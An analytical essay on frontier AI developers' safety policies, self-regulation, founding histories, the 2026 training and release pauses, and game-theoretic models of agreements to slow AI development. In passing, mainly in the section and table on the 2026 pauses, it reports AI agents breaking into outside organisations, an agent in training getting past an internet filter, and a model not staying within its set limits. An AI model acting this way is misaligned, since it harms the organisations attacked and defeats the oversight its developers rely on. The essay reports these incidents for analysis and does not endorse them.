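Both sides can agree that Anthropic never had to break its rule, because it was free to rewrite the rule before it became burdensome. Any voluntary policy has this weakness. Anthropic revised its policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Most of the revisions were minor. In April it added that it might pause even when the policy didn't require it to, and in July it reduced the group guaranteed access to its unredacted Risk Reports from all staff with normal clearance to 200 employees.

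The new policy also reverses the old competitor clause. Previously, Anthropic committed to strong safeguards but could lower them if rivals were careless. It now makes weaker promises and strengthens them in three situations, two of which concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.
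- If every rival that has such a model, or soon will, can make that case, Anthropic will delay until it has matched their safety.
- If one rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

Safety improvements also have tipping points, which depend on their cost. One company's example is enough for a cheap improvement to spread, but a company may not adopt an expensive one until every rival has. If five companies all waited for every rival in this way, none would adopt it. A company with a clear lead could adopt it first, but recent leads have been short.

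Anthropic can still cite its rivals' risks as a reason to go ahead, but it must then publish the comparison. If the argument plays a major role, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, must both approve.

Other companies have not clearly followed Anthropic in weakening their promises. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI said in August it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework and applying tougher safeguards in training. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI says in *People must remain in control of the future* that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage and that it often doesn't know whether other developers follow comparable standards. On 30 November, Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models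 to improve safety* reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed early training of its next one by six weeks.

Both companies slowed down during a close race, though Anthropic had already dropped its promise to do so. The pauses followed months of alarm about AI systems breaking into other companies' computers, so they may be better evidence of the effect of a public scandal than of the strength of written policies.

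### Which companies are more careful

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, asks outside experts to grade developers on safety. The table lists the December 2025 grades alongside two facts from the first section and earlier in this one.

| Company | Grade, December 2025 | Safety policy by October 2025 | ECI score, data to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
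| Anthropic | C+ | Yes | 161.0 |
| OpenAI | C+ | Yes | 161.3 |
| Google DeepMind | C | Yes | 155.1 |
| xAI | D | Yes | 148.9 |
| Z.ai | D | No | 152.7 |
| Meta | D | Yes | 154.6 |
| DeepSeek | D | No | 149.7 |
| Alibaba | D− | No | 153.2 |

Company size explains little about the grades. Google, Meta and Alibaba are all very large companies, and their grades run from C to D−. Position in the race fits the grades better, because the three companies with the best models also have the three best grades. Among the rest, there is no clear connection between how the companies rank on grades and on model scores. A declared mission might explain why Anthropic and OpenAI come first, but Google DeepMind, which belongs to an ordinary public company, is close behind.

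Eight companies are too few to show which of these factors matters. The leaders are also the first to build models that need strong safeguards, and they receive the most attention from journalists and officials. The grades depend heavily on what companies publish, so a careful but secretive developer would get a low grade. The grades also don't contradict the race models, since a leader under pressure from a close rival can still be more careful than the companies behind it.

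In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a leading company has more influence in moving others towards better practices, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. He is Anthropic's chief executive, so the argument supports what his company already does.

Release reports are a more direct test, because a company either publishes its safety results with a new model or doesn't. Anthropic has generally done so. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's first safety document about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and took about six weeks to publish a report. The companies responsible for these lapses included both leading and trailing developers, and they varied widely in size.

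They didn't set off a cascade, and companies kept publishing reports. Since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish one with each new frontier model, so publishing a report is now weaker evidence of a company's own standards. The report's quality may be better evidence, but quality is harder to enforce. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that a law could define a useful report in a way a reluctant company couldn't get around. He notes that Anthropic already writes one document to satisfy California's law and a separate policy for itself.

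### Nuclear operators and chemical companies

Other dangerous industries have also tried to police themselves, with very different results.

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year American nuclear operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees explains that they took the inspections seriously because a major accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. INPO's teams, which include engineers from other companies, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. Chief executives learn one another's grades at a private meeting, and the industry's insurer uses the grades in setting premiums.

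Embarrassment in front of colleagues wasn't always enough. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the federal regulator shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the owner's board, and the top executives left. Across the industry, unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. The government tightened its own rules over the same period, so not all of the improvement was due to INPO.

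In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical manufacturers responded with Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that every member of their trade association had to adopt from 1989. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members. Members did not improve faster after joining, and by some measures they improved more slowly.

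During those years members largely reported on their own progress, and the association didn't expel companies that ignored the codes. A company could therefore benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the work to others. The association later required outside certification.

INPO worked better because it could discover bad practice and bring consequences for it. Experts inspected the plants, executives and the insurer acted on what they found, and a regulator could close a plant that ignored them. INPO also had more than fifty member companies, many more than there are frontier AI developers, so self-regulation did not depend on there being very few companies. It helped that most operators then supplied electricity in separate regions at regulated prices, so a company lost no customers by helping another run its reactor safely.

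As with nuclear operators, one AI developer's failure can hurt the others. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, for example, raised doubts about the whole industry. But AI developers' arrangements for checking one another are much closer to those of early Responsible Care than to the nuclear operators'. Anthropic must obtain a full outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Its annual outside check covers whether it followed its procedures, not whether its models are safe. Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to give outside evaluators working inside their companies the same access as employees. According to thezvi, the evaluators have received less than that, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

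## Whether idealistic developers stay cautious

Because outside checks are this weak, safety depends a lot on who runs the companies. The case for a concentrated field assumes that cautious people can run the few frontier companies, and the founders of several leading companies have presented themselves as cautious. Whether they are depends on their motives, their company's legal structure, and what they do when caution would set the company back.

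The best evidence of founders' motives is what they wrote in private or before they had a company to promote. But even sincere founders can be wrong about what is safe, and they may not stay in charge.

Founders set up legal structures, such as a nonprofit board or a trust, so that the mission survives if they leave or change their minds. The documents show only that the structure exists. A case in which the people in control used it to stop something profitable, and the decision held, would be much stronger evidence that it protects the mission.

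When a developer gives up something for safety that its rivals keep, that is evidence that its ideals still make it cautious. Careful behaviour that also pleases customers or lawyers is weaker evidence, because an ordinary company would have the same reasons for it.

### One careful team or many AIs

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Two years later Hassabis met Elon Musk, who said he was building rockets partly so that humanity could survive a disaster on Earth. Hassabis suggested adding AI to the list of possible disasters, according to Readly's *The control key* (2023).

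Hassabis hoped that something close to a single careful team would handle the most dangerous stage of the work. On DeepMind's podcast in 2022, he said it might be best, as that stage approached, to stop making systems more powerful and study them in detail. He imagined gathering leading mathematicians and scientists to help. This plan needs a long lead, since a rival a few weeks behind would overtake the team while it was studying.

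Musk and Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, saw the danger in one team controlling AI. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a nonprofit that would hold the technology for the world. The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection that draws on court documents. A month later he added that safety should be "a first-class requirement" and suggested that five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, should decide how to use the technology when the right use wasn't obvious.

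Musk and Altman announced OpenAI in December 2015. Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that one school of thought favoured many AIs and another a small number, and that "we think probably many is good" (reprinted in Afflictor's *We Want AI To Be Widespread*). Altman reasoned in the same interview, quoted by Elektor, that most people are good and together can contain the bad ones. He expected many AIs to restrain an occasional bad actor in the same way, and thought this safer than a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else.

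OpenAI's founders wanted to develop powerful AI before Google did, but they also wanted many AIs of similar strength. These aims are hard to reconcile, because the second requires that nobody win the race by much. Musk preferred getting there first and then sharing the technology to letting technology or government elites hide the most powerful AI, according to a Vanity Fair profile excerpted by pbokelly (2017) in *Elon Musk's Billion-Dollar Crusade to Stop the A.I. Apocalypse*. Everyone else would then have to trust the winner to give away its advantage when nobody could force it to.

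The founders' fear of AI seems to have been real. Altman published two essays on the dangers of machine intelligence in 2015, before OpenAI existed, and *[Linkpost] Sam Altman’s 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2* reproduces them. He expressed the same concern in private emails to Musk, where he also wrote a good deal about beating DeepMind. The two motives supported each other, since anyone who thinks a rival is dangerous has a moral reason to want to win.

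### Less openness and more rivalry

Three weeks after OpenAI's launch, someone whose name is redacted in court documents wrote to Musk that sharing AI research openly might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied that it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building AI. The "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was still right for the time being because it helped with recruitment, and Musk replied "Yup" to the email.

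This exchange is evidence against the claim that OpenAI abandoned openness only when money was at stake, and OpenAI (2024) published it for that reason after Musk sued. It also reflects badly on OpenAI, because the leaders were telling one another that openness was temporary while it helped them hire people who believed in it. They didn't hide the reservation completely, since in March 2016 Greg Brockman, another founder, told a Wired fact-checker that OpenAI might not immediately share a potentially dangerous technology.

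The original announcement contained a similar reservation. OpenAI wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", as Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) both quoted at the time. The copy now on OpenAI's website (OpenAI, 2015) reads "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The edit may have been meant to fix a clumsy phrase, but it removed the only limit on sharing.

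OpenAI's founders had described it as a neutral group that wanted humanity to win rather than any particular company, but it had to compete for staff from its first day. On the morning of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's recruits, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Ten weeks later, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI would either hire the best people in the world or lose. He told Brockman to offer higher salaries.

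The cost of computing power then became a bigger problem than pay. OpenAI says it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars a year for computing. It had announced funding of $1 billion but received less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors. By OpenAI's account, Musk wanted a majority stake in a new for-profit company, control of its board and the post of chief executive. OpenAI's other leaders refused because they thought no individual should have absolute control. Musk left in February 2018, planning to build a competitor within Tesla. OpenAI published this account while defending itself against his lawsuit, but it supported much of the account with his emails.

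### The promise to stop competing

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI said it worried that the final stage of AGI development might become a race without time for proper precautions. It promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It would work out the details case by case, but said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

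The clause is a sensible response to the problem Armstrong and colleagues modelled, in which a leader and its close rival would both do better if the rival withdrew visibly and permanently. The charter was an attempt to announce such a withdrawal in advance.

For that to work, the leader has to believe the promise to withdraw. But OpenAI alone decides whether another project is close enough, shares its values and takes safety seriously, and it can decide that the project fails on any of these. Two developers with the same clause might each wait for the other to withdraw, because each could think itself slightly ahead or slightly more careful. A leader unsure whether its rival would withdraw would still have to hurry.

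OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to building AGI has become far more expensive to keep. In 2018 OpenAI had no major product and had raised perhaps $135 million in donations. By the spring of 2026 investors valued it at $852 billion, and much of that value would disappear if it stopped competing. Anthropic is at least a plausible candidate for such a project, but the two companies were still overtaking each other in November 2026.

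Few AI developers have been willing to merge their efforts voluntarily. In about 2019, Hassabis reportedly turned down a proposal from OpenAI for a joint venture on advanced AI.

### What became of the legal structures

DeepMind's founders tried to protect their mission when they sold the company to Google. Google promised not to use their technology for military purposes and agreed to an ethics board, which reportedly met only once. The founders then spent years trying to make DeepMind more independent. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended those talks. According to the newspaper, the founders had wanted a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control powerful AI. DeepMind had little bargaining power because it relied on Google for money and computing power.

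Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, in 2023. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive and became the unit's chairman (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026). Google says that he has a larger role in science and long-term strategy. But three DeepMind engineers told Fortune that the rest of the company is gradually absorbing the laboratory and that power is moving from London to California (*How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling*, 2026).

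OpenAI had more formal protection for its mission. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control and capped investors' returns, because it had found no existing legal structure that let it raise enough money while serving its mission. The nonprofit's board had a legal duty to the mission and could dismiss the chief executive.

OpenAI's board fired chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The episode shows that the board's legal control gave it little power when staff and an investor could rebuild the company elsewhere. It doesn't prove that the board would have failed to stop a dangerous model,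 because the dispute wasn't clearly about safety.

Sutskever testified in 2025 that OpenAI's board also discussed a merger with Anthropic during those five days, but the talks quickly ended without a deal. A merger would have reduced the number of frontier developers by one, roughly in line with the charter.

OpenAI reorganised again in October 2025, after pressure from the attorneys general of California and Delaware led it to drop a plan to end the nonprofit's control. The for-profit arm became a *public benefit corporation*, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received a stake then worth $130 billion, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026). The reorganisation removed the limit on investors' returns. In exchange, the attorneys general secured a safety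 committee that can halt a release, and a rule that directors must consider only the mission when deciding safety questions.

The foundation's $130 billion stake in the company makes this arrangement harder to judge. The foundation can do a lot of good with that money, but holding the company back would greatly reduce the value of its stake.

Musk's lawsuit could have tested whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. He asked for about $150 billion, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 reorganisation, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted its finding and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports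 that the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure.

Musk said he would appeal but had not formally appealed by August, according to a Chinese-language legal commentary on Mondaq. His claims that OpenAI and Microsoft had illegally restricted competition were still undecided. The judge also doubted those claims, because she saw "fierce competition" in the AI industry.

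Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started a public benefit corporation in 2021. They later gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, the right to choose a majority of the company's directors. This protects the mission from investors better than an ordinary board would, but a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust without its members' consent. Anthropic hasn't had a public crisis like OpenAI's in 2023, so nobody knows whether the Trust could dismiss a popular chief executive and make the decision last. In February 2026, the company dropped its promise to pause, and the Trust didn't prevent it.

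Outsiders cannot yet confirm that any of these structures has stopped its company from doing something profitable. Some may have done so privately, since a board that talks managers out of a risky release may never announce it. But the two structures that came into open conflict with financial interests or staff, DeepMind's and OpenAI's, both lost.

### Conduct under cost

A sacrifice is evidence of a company's idealism only if a less idealistic company would probably have acted differently. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 90% of idealistic developers and 70% of ordinary ones would pause after a public scandal. Someone who thought a developer equally likely to be either should raise the probability that it is idealistic from 50% to only 56% after seeing it pause. If half of idealistic developers but only 5% of ordinary ones would refuse a certain lucrative contract, a refusal should raise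 the probability from 50% to 91%. Refusing the contract can therefore be better evidence than pausing, even if it is the smaller sacrifice.

Anthropic showed some restraint early on. It trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI then launched ChatGPT in November and took most of the new market, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. No rival slowed down in the meantime. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, but a year later it advertised Claude 3 Opus as better than its competitors on most common tests.

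In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling very capable AI. Former employees told reporters that the research team never received that much. The team's two leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had come second to "shiny products".

The American military gave three developers a similar choice in 2026. Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons without human control, and the government turned against the company, as Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* recounts. OpenAI quickly took up the work, although it said its own agreement contained similar limits. Despite the condition DeepMind's founders had placed on the sale, Google agreed to terms that *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* describes as allowing essentially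 any use the government wants. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who had tried to prevent the agreement, resigned.

Anthropic's refusal is the best evidence of idealism in this group, because the company lost business that its rivals welcomed. But the refusal was about how a customer would use the models, and a company that turns down a contract can still race to build the next model.

### The pauses of 2026

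The pauses in training and release relate more directly to the race. OpenAI described its August measures in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic described its own measures in a post at the end of August. The Press Trust of India reported what triggered OpenAI's September pause, and Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the shelved release.

| 2026 | What the developer stopped | What led to it | What happened next |
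|---|---|---|---|
| August, OpenAI | Internal work on GPT-6 Astra without stronger controls; training to prepare models for release, for two weeks; its largest planned training run, until 28 August | The break-in at Hugging Face and signs of Critical ability in cyberattacks | Selected customers got Astra from 3 September |
| August, Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking ability; riskier training environments, for several weeks | Its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests | It released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September |
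| September, OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | An agent in training got past an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot | Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon |
| September, OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits set for it | It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
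| November, Anthropic | General release of new advanced models; early training of its next model, for six weeks | Months of incidents with AI agents across the industry | Too recent to judge |

Accounts of the September pause differ. The Associated Press linked it to incidents that summer in which OpenAI's agents probed American government websites.

These delays were short. OpenAI gave up one release and was selling a newer version the next month. It complained of a competitive disadvantage, but there is little sign that its business suffered. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearly $70 billion at the end of September, compared with an earlier report of more than $40 billion in mid-August. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, but customers were evidently not leaving in large numbers.

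Anthropic's six-week delay in November may be a bigger sacrifice, because six weeks is nearly as long as a typical recent lead at the frontier. Anthropic also topped the main rankings at the time, so it had a lead to lose.

There is little sign that one company's pause made another slow down. Anthropic's August measures overlapped with OpenAI's, but Anthropic had to account for break-ins of its own. When OpenAI stopped most work on its strongest models in September, Anthropic and Google kept releasing theirs. Several leaders did support calls for the whole industry to slow down, but that support didn't require them to do so until the others agreed.

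The pauses are also weaker evidence of idealism than they seem. An agent that escapes during training exposes its developer to lawsuits, investigations and embarrassment, so even a company that cared only about profit would have good reason to stop and fix the problem. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta, which has no special mission or structure, had also delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. Google gave Gemini 4 Carbon to a limited group first. If ordinary companies hold models back too, much of the caution probably comes from the danger itself and the publicity around it.

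A delay would reveal more about a developer's caution if it followed a problem that nobody outside the company knew about. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest, since it followed internal tests. But it came days after OpenAI announced a pause, when another incident would have been especially damaging.

### How idealism adds competitors

People who worry about AI have repeatedly responded by founding another company to build it.

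| Developer | Founded | Where the founders came from | Why they wanted a new company |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2015 | Google and other technology companies, start-ups and universities | To keep Google from controlling advanced AI |
| Anthropic | 2021 | OpenAI | To give safety a larger place in the work |
| xAI | 2023 | Musk, a founder of OpenAI, with researchers from several laboratories | To build a "truth-seeking" alternative to OpenAI |
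| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Sutskever, another founder of OpenAI, with two partners | To work on safety without pressure to sell products |

Three of these are among the nine leading companies in Epoch AI's June figures. The effort to put cautious people in charge of the few leading developers has therefore helped to increase their number. When Musk announced the project that became xAI, *AI 8 people can do reasonable things* mocked him for launching a second AI laboratory after his first had, in its view, gone disastrously wrong.

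The founders reply that if they stayed out, less careful people would lead AI development. Altman made this argument in his first email to Musk, and Anthropic's founders have made much the same one. It has some force. Suppose a careless company working alone would cause a disaster 40% of the time, and a careful newcomer would do so 10% of the time. If only the first powerful AI matters and each company is equally likely to build it, the newcomer lowers the risk from 40% to 25%. Its arrival would do net harm only if the added pressure raised both companies' risk by more than 15 percentage points.

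The newcomer can increase the risk even if nobody rushes. If both companies will build a dangerous system, and either one's failure is enough for a disaster, the chance that both succeed is 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%. The risk rises from 40% to 46% because the careful company joins the careless one without replacing it. The reply therefore works best if one winner takes the whole field, which is also when the pressure to rush is greatest.

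The number of existing developers also matters. In Gan's main calibration, the second developer adds far more risk than the fourth, so a careful founder needs a much stronger justification for becoming a lone developer's first rival than for joining three existing competitors. OpenAI's founders were closer to the first case in 2015, although Facebook and others were already spending heavily on AI research. If someone else would soon have challenged Google anyway, OpenAI only made the race start earlier.

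Altman and Musk feared Google and founded OpenAI to restrain it, but OpenAI made Google move faster. Google had built chatbots but had not released them widely when ChatGPT appeared. Within five months, it had launched a public chatbot and announced the merger of its two laboratories. This doesn't settle whether the world is safer with OpenAI in it, since without it Google might have become just as fast later, with nobody to check its claims or compete for its staff.

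A new laboratory can also make the old one less careful if the people who care most about safety leave to join it, because the old one loses their votes, their expertise and their willingness to object. If Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, they might have changed its decisions, or they might have lost every argument. Using internal records to compare how the two laboratories handled similar decisions before and after the split could help show which was more likely. The emails from Musk's lawsuit suggest that such records can reveal a lot.

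Outsiders can already test one of the founders' claims, that a careless company will replace a careful one that stops. When OpenAI paused in September, Anthropic and Google gained ground, and their safety grades from the Future of Life Institute were close to OpenAI's. Most Chinese developers were too far behind to benefit from a delay of a few weeks. In a close race among three similarly cautious companies, the one that pauses mostly gives up its place to another much like it. A founder can still argue that a permanent exit would be different, or that the next company in line might one day be reckless, but neither is a good reason to refuse a six-week pause.

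## Agreements among developers to slow down

If every leading developer pauses at once, none of them loses its place to a rival. The fifth premise of the case for a concentrated field is that a few companies can reach and keep such an agreement, while many can't. Economists have long studied a similar problem in *cartels*, groups of competitors that agree to limit competition, usually to keep prices high. Every member gains while the agreement lasts, but each could gain more for a while by breaking it.

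### The cartel calculation

Suppose *N* equal firms share a market that earns 1 unit of profit a year while they all keep an agreement, so each gets 1/*N*. A firm that breaks the agreement takes the whole market for a year and then loses its share for good. Whether a firm breaks it depends on the weight it gives to future profit. At a weight of 0.9, a pound next year is worth 90p today, and a pound the year after is worth 81p.

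1. A firm that keeps the agreement gets 1/*N* every year. With a weight of *w*, all those years together are worth 1/*N* divided by (1 − *w*).
2. A firm that breaks the agreement gets 1 this year and nothing afterwards.
3. Keeping the agreement is therefore at least as good when *w* is 1 − 1/*N* or more.

Two firms need a weight of 0.50, three need 0.67 and ten need 0.90. Most of the increase comes from the first few added firms. The third adds 0.17, while the tenth adds only about 0.01.

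An agreement to slow AI development could be harder to keep than this, because a developer can train a model in secret and because a large enough lead might end the contest. The table adds each complication separately.

| Firms | Weight needed if rivals notice after one year | If rivals notice after three years | If rivals notice after one year, but cheating has a 20% chance of winning the market for good |
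|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.93 | No weight is enough |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.97 | No weight is enough |

For an agreement to hold, two firms that take three years to notice cheating must put almost the same weight on future profits as five firms that notice within a year. The chance that cheating wins a firm the whole market for good undermines an agreement more than slow detection does. In a five-firm agreement, each firm keeps a fifth of the market. If cheating offers a one-in-five chance of permanently winning all of it, plus a year's extra profit, no amount of patience will keep a firm honest. With two firms, the agreement becomes impossible only when that chance reaches one half.

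Other differences make an AI agreement easier to keep. A developer that restarts a dangerous race might destroy itself, a risk that a firm undercutting a price cartel doesn't face. Small members are also less of a threat to an AI agreement. In a price cartel, a firm with 5% of the market needs to put a weight of 0.95 on future profits to stay in, because it gains so much by taking everyone else's customers. An AI company that is far behind can't take the market by carrying on while the others pause, at least until it catches up.

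### What makes cooperation worth the risk

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that help companies cooperate on safety, and the number of companies isn't one of them. Companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust one another, if they all gain a lot from cooperating, and if they all lose a lot when none of them cooperate. It also helps if a company loses little by cooperating alone and gains little by taking advantage of the others' cooperation.

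A made-up example shows how these conditions work together. Two developers each gain 10 if both slow down and lose 2 if both race. If only one slows down, it loses 6 and the other gains 8. A developer should then slow down only if it thinks there is at least a two-in-three chance that its rival will too. A one-in-three chance would be enough if a developer that slowed down alone lost 3 instead of 6, or if each lost 5 instead of 2 when both raced. But if a developer gained 12 by racing while its rival slowed down, each would race even if it trusted the other completely.

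By these standards, the leading AI companies had some reason to cooperate in 2026. No company was far ahead, OpenAI's customers didn't leave when it paused, and the break-in at Hugging Face damaged the whole industry's reputation. But OpenAI's complaint that it didn't know its rivals' standards suggests that the companies didn't trust each other much. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

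Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, suggest building trust through joint research, outside oversight and rewards for meeting safety standards. They also want to correct mistaken beliefs about AI development. They warn that describing companies as purely profit-driven can be self-fulfilling, since a developer that expects its rivals to act only for profit has less reason to hold back.

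### When developers can see each other stop

Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia University modelled this problem twice in 2026. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where firms can pause and resume, they find that restraint is easier to sustain when the danger is greater, safety research is faster, and firms are more patient. But when the danger is low, firms may still race even if safety research almost keeps up with development at full speed.

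In the other model, from *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms advance at a fixed speed until they stop permanently, and only further development creates danger. Suppose another month of work would raise a firm's profits by 3% for good. The firm continues as long as that month's risk of disaster is below 3%, even if its rival has stopped. Once the risk is higher, it would rather stop, provided its rival stops too.

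If each firm can see at once when the other stops, neither goes past that point. A firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and will have no reason to continue alone. Fudenberg and Koh note that the same reasoning applies to any number of firms. The last one still working would choose to stop, so the one before it can safely stop, and so on back to the first. Ten developers could therefore stop as reliably as two, given perfect visibility and full confidence that everyone is rational.

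This result is consistent with the cartel calculation because the incentives to break the agreement differ. A member of a price cartel always gains at first by cheating, whereas in this model, once the technology is dangerous enough, a firm that continues development while the others stop risks its existing profits for too small an improvement.

The result depends on firms learning quickly that a rival has stopped. If the news takes too long, both may race until disaster is certain. If it travels fast enough, both eventually stop, but each tries to stop second, so they go past the safe point by an amount roughly proportional to the delay.

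The outcome also depends on how much the firms trust each other. The researchers add to their model a chance that the rival will never stop, whatever the danger. If each firm thinks this is likely enough, both race to disaster. At a moderate level of trust, they may either stop or race to disaster. Learning sooner whether a rival has stopped can at first make matters worse, because a firm that expects to find out soon is tempted to wait and see.

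The number of developers could still matter because it affects how much each developer can trust the others to stop. If each rival has an independent 5% chance of being one that would never stop, a developer with one rival can be 95% confident that everyone else is willing to stop. With nine rivals, its confidence falls to 63%.

Real developers are far from able to see all of each other's progress. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model, more powerful than the GPT-6 Astra it had just launched, had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Its rivals could see Astra, but OpenAI chose when to tell them about the stronger model. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, this kind of secrecy makes restraint harder, so an agreement that covered only released models would leave much of the temptation to race in place.

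### One developer's restraint and a common rule

Gan estimates how much a single developer could reduce risk by slowing down on its own. In his main calibration, three competing developers face a 75% risk of catastrophe. If one of them cuts the share of its computing power that goes to capability research from 50% to 0.06%, the level a common rule would set, its two rivals slow down as well, but only to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, compared with 6% if all three followed the rule. One developer's restraint therefore achieves about 27% of the risk reduction that the common rule would.

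In this model, a third of the developers stopping achieves a little less than a third of the benefit of everyone stopping, so stopping alone still helps somewhat. Milder restraint has a similar result. A developer that alone cuts research to 10% of its computing power achieves 30% of what the same limit would achieve if everyone kept to it.

Whether rivals respond to one developer's small slowdown by slowing down too depends on the number of developers, *N*. By Gan's formula, they do so if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the value that each developer keeps whoever wins. The threshold is 0 for two developers, 3 for three and 8 for four. Gan sets the prize at three times that value, so one developer's small slowdown encourages a single rival to slow down, has no effect on two rivals, and gives three or more a reason to speed up. When one developer slows down, a strong rival becomes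 so likely to win that extra speed improves its chances less than before, while extra speed improves the chances of one of many weak rivals more than before. This somewhat supports the fifth premise, because restraint spreads more easily in a small group even without an agreement.

Even if a common rule could delay the most advanced system by no more than a year, it would reduce the risk to 47%, which is lower than if one developer stopped almost completely.

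Promises alone wouldn't be enough to keep the developers to either rule. Another month of delay would reduce the hazard by less than each developer requires to justify waiting when it is competing, so each would gain by speeding up again, especially if it could do so secretly.

### What the companies agreed to in 2026

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused, according to Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). Elon Musk signed the letter and founded xAI the same year.

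In January 2026 an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would join, and he answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said such a deal was very hard to make enforceable. In June Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. These statements fit the logic of the stag hunt, a game in which each player prefers to cooperate if the others do.

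The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), followed on 28 July. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to Fortune (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, in case the world needs them. They didn't ask any company to slow down. According to Axios, Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

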